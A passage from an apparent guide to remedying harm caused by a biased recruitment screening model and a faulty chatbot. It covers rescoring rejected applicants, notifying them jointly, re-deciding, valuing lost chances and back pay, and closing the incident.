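Correcting the model does not change earlier decisions. Because the recruitment firm kept its records, the software company can rescore all 524 rejected applications with the corrected model. Suppose the model now recommends 34 of them, from 21 women and 13 men. A recruiter should also read the applications just below the cut-off, since the corrected model makes mistakes too.

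This method doesn't require the firm to know anyone's sex. It also includes men harmed by the same fault, which is fair and makes a claim of favouritism less likely. In Britain, some of those men might have their own claim. Since 2024, section 19A of the *Equality Act 2010* has allowed people outside a protected group to claim if a rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as the group.

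Rescoring won't find applicants whom a recruiter rejected against the model's advice. Someone who didn't make the original decisions has to reread those applications with the names removed.

The response to a harmful output starts with the conversation logs. If the chatbot gave 14 May as the closing date instead of 4 May, the firm can search them for the wrong date, contact everyone who received it and accept their late applications. If the chatbot told someone to stop taking medication, a trained person should contact that user immediately, before anyone investigates the cause.

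Sometimes a firm cannot identify the people it harmed. Nobody can list the renters who never saw a housing advert on Facebook, and the settlement terms that the Justice Department summarises include no payments to them. A firm that deletes its rejected applications early may also be unable to identify the applicants it harmed.

#### Telling them

The insurer and the recruitment firm should send one joint letter, because two different accounts would confuse people. The letter should say in plain words that a fault in the screening software may have affected the person's application, and explain what the firms have corrected and what they are offering. It should also name someone who can answer questions. Candidates shouldn't have to give up their legal rights in order to have their applications reconsidered.

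Delay in notifying candidates can do further harm. In the United States, a candidate normally has 180 days to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, or 300 days where a state agency also enforces the law. If the firms spend a year perfecting the letter, some candidates may learn of the problem too late to file a charge.

#### Deciding again

Someone with the authority to change the result should make the new decision. The best remedy is usually the opportunity the person lost. The insurer can interview the 34 candidates now if it still has vacancies, or offer them interviews in the next intake if it doesn't.

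The insurer shouldn't withdraw offers from people it has already hired. They did nothing wrong, and cancelling results because too many successful candidates were men would repeat the problem in *Ricci*. Adding interviews costs more but avoids harming a second group of people.

#### Paying compensation

A later interview doesn't compensate a candidate for wages she has already lost. One way to value that loss is to multiply what she would have gained from the job by her chance of getting it. The insurer interviewed 476 people for 50 jobs, so the average chance was about 10.5%. If the job would have left a candidate £6,000 better off before she found other work, her lost chance is worth about £630. A stronger candidate had a better chance and should receive more. A British tribunal could also award compensation for injury to feelings.

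Unequal pay is simpler to correct because the insurer employs the people affected and has records of their pay. Suppose a drafting tool suggested starting salaries that were £600 a year too low for 150 women hired steadily over two years. Raising their pay would cost £90,000 a year. Back pay would cost about another £90,000, since they have worked there for one year on average. The insurer needs to correct the salaries as well as the tool, or the women will remain underpaid even after the tool passes every test.

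The firms may argue for months about who caused the fault, and the candidates shouldn't have to wait for them to finish. The contract should therefore name one firm to pay first and recover the others' shares later, as far as the law allows. SafeRent and Earnest both had to change their practices as well as pay.

#### Closing the incident

The insurer should close the incident only when the correction has passed its tests and every affected person the firms could find has had an offer. The recruitment firm adds CVs with part-time histories to its fixed test set to catch any recurrence of the fault before the next update goes live. It also records who will check the live figures once 680 women have applied. Until then, the firms can record that they have corrected the model, but they cannot yet claim that the gap has gone.
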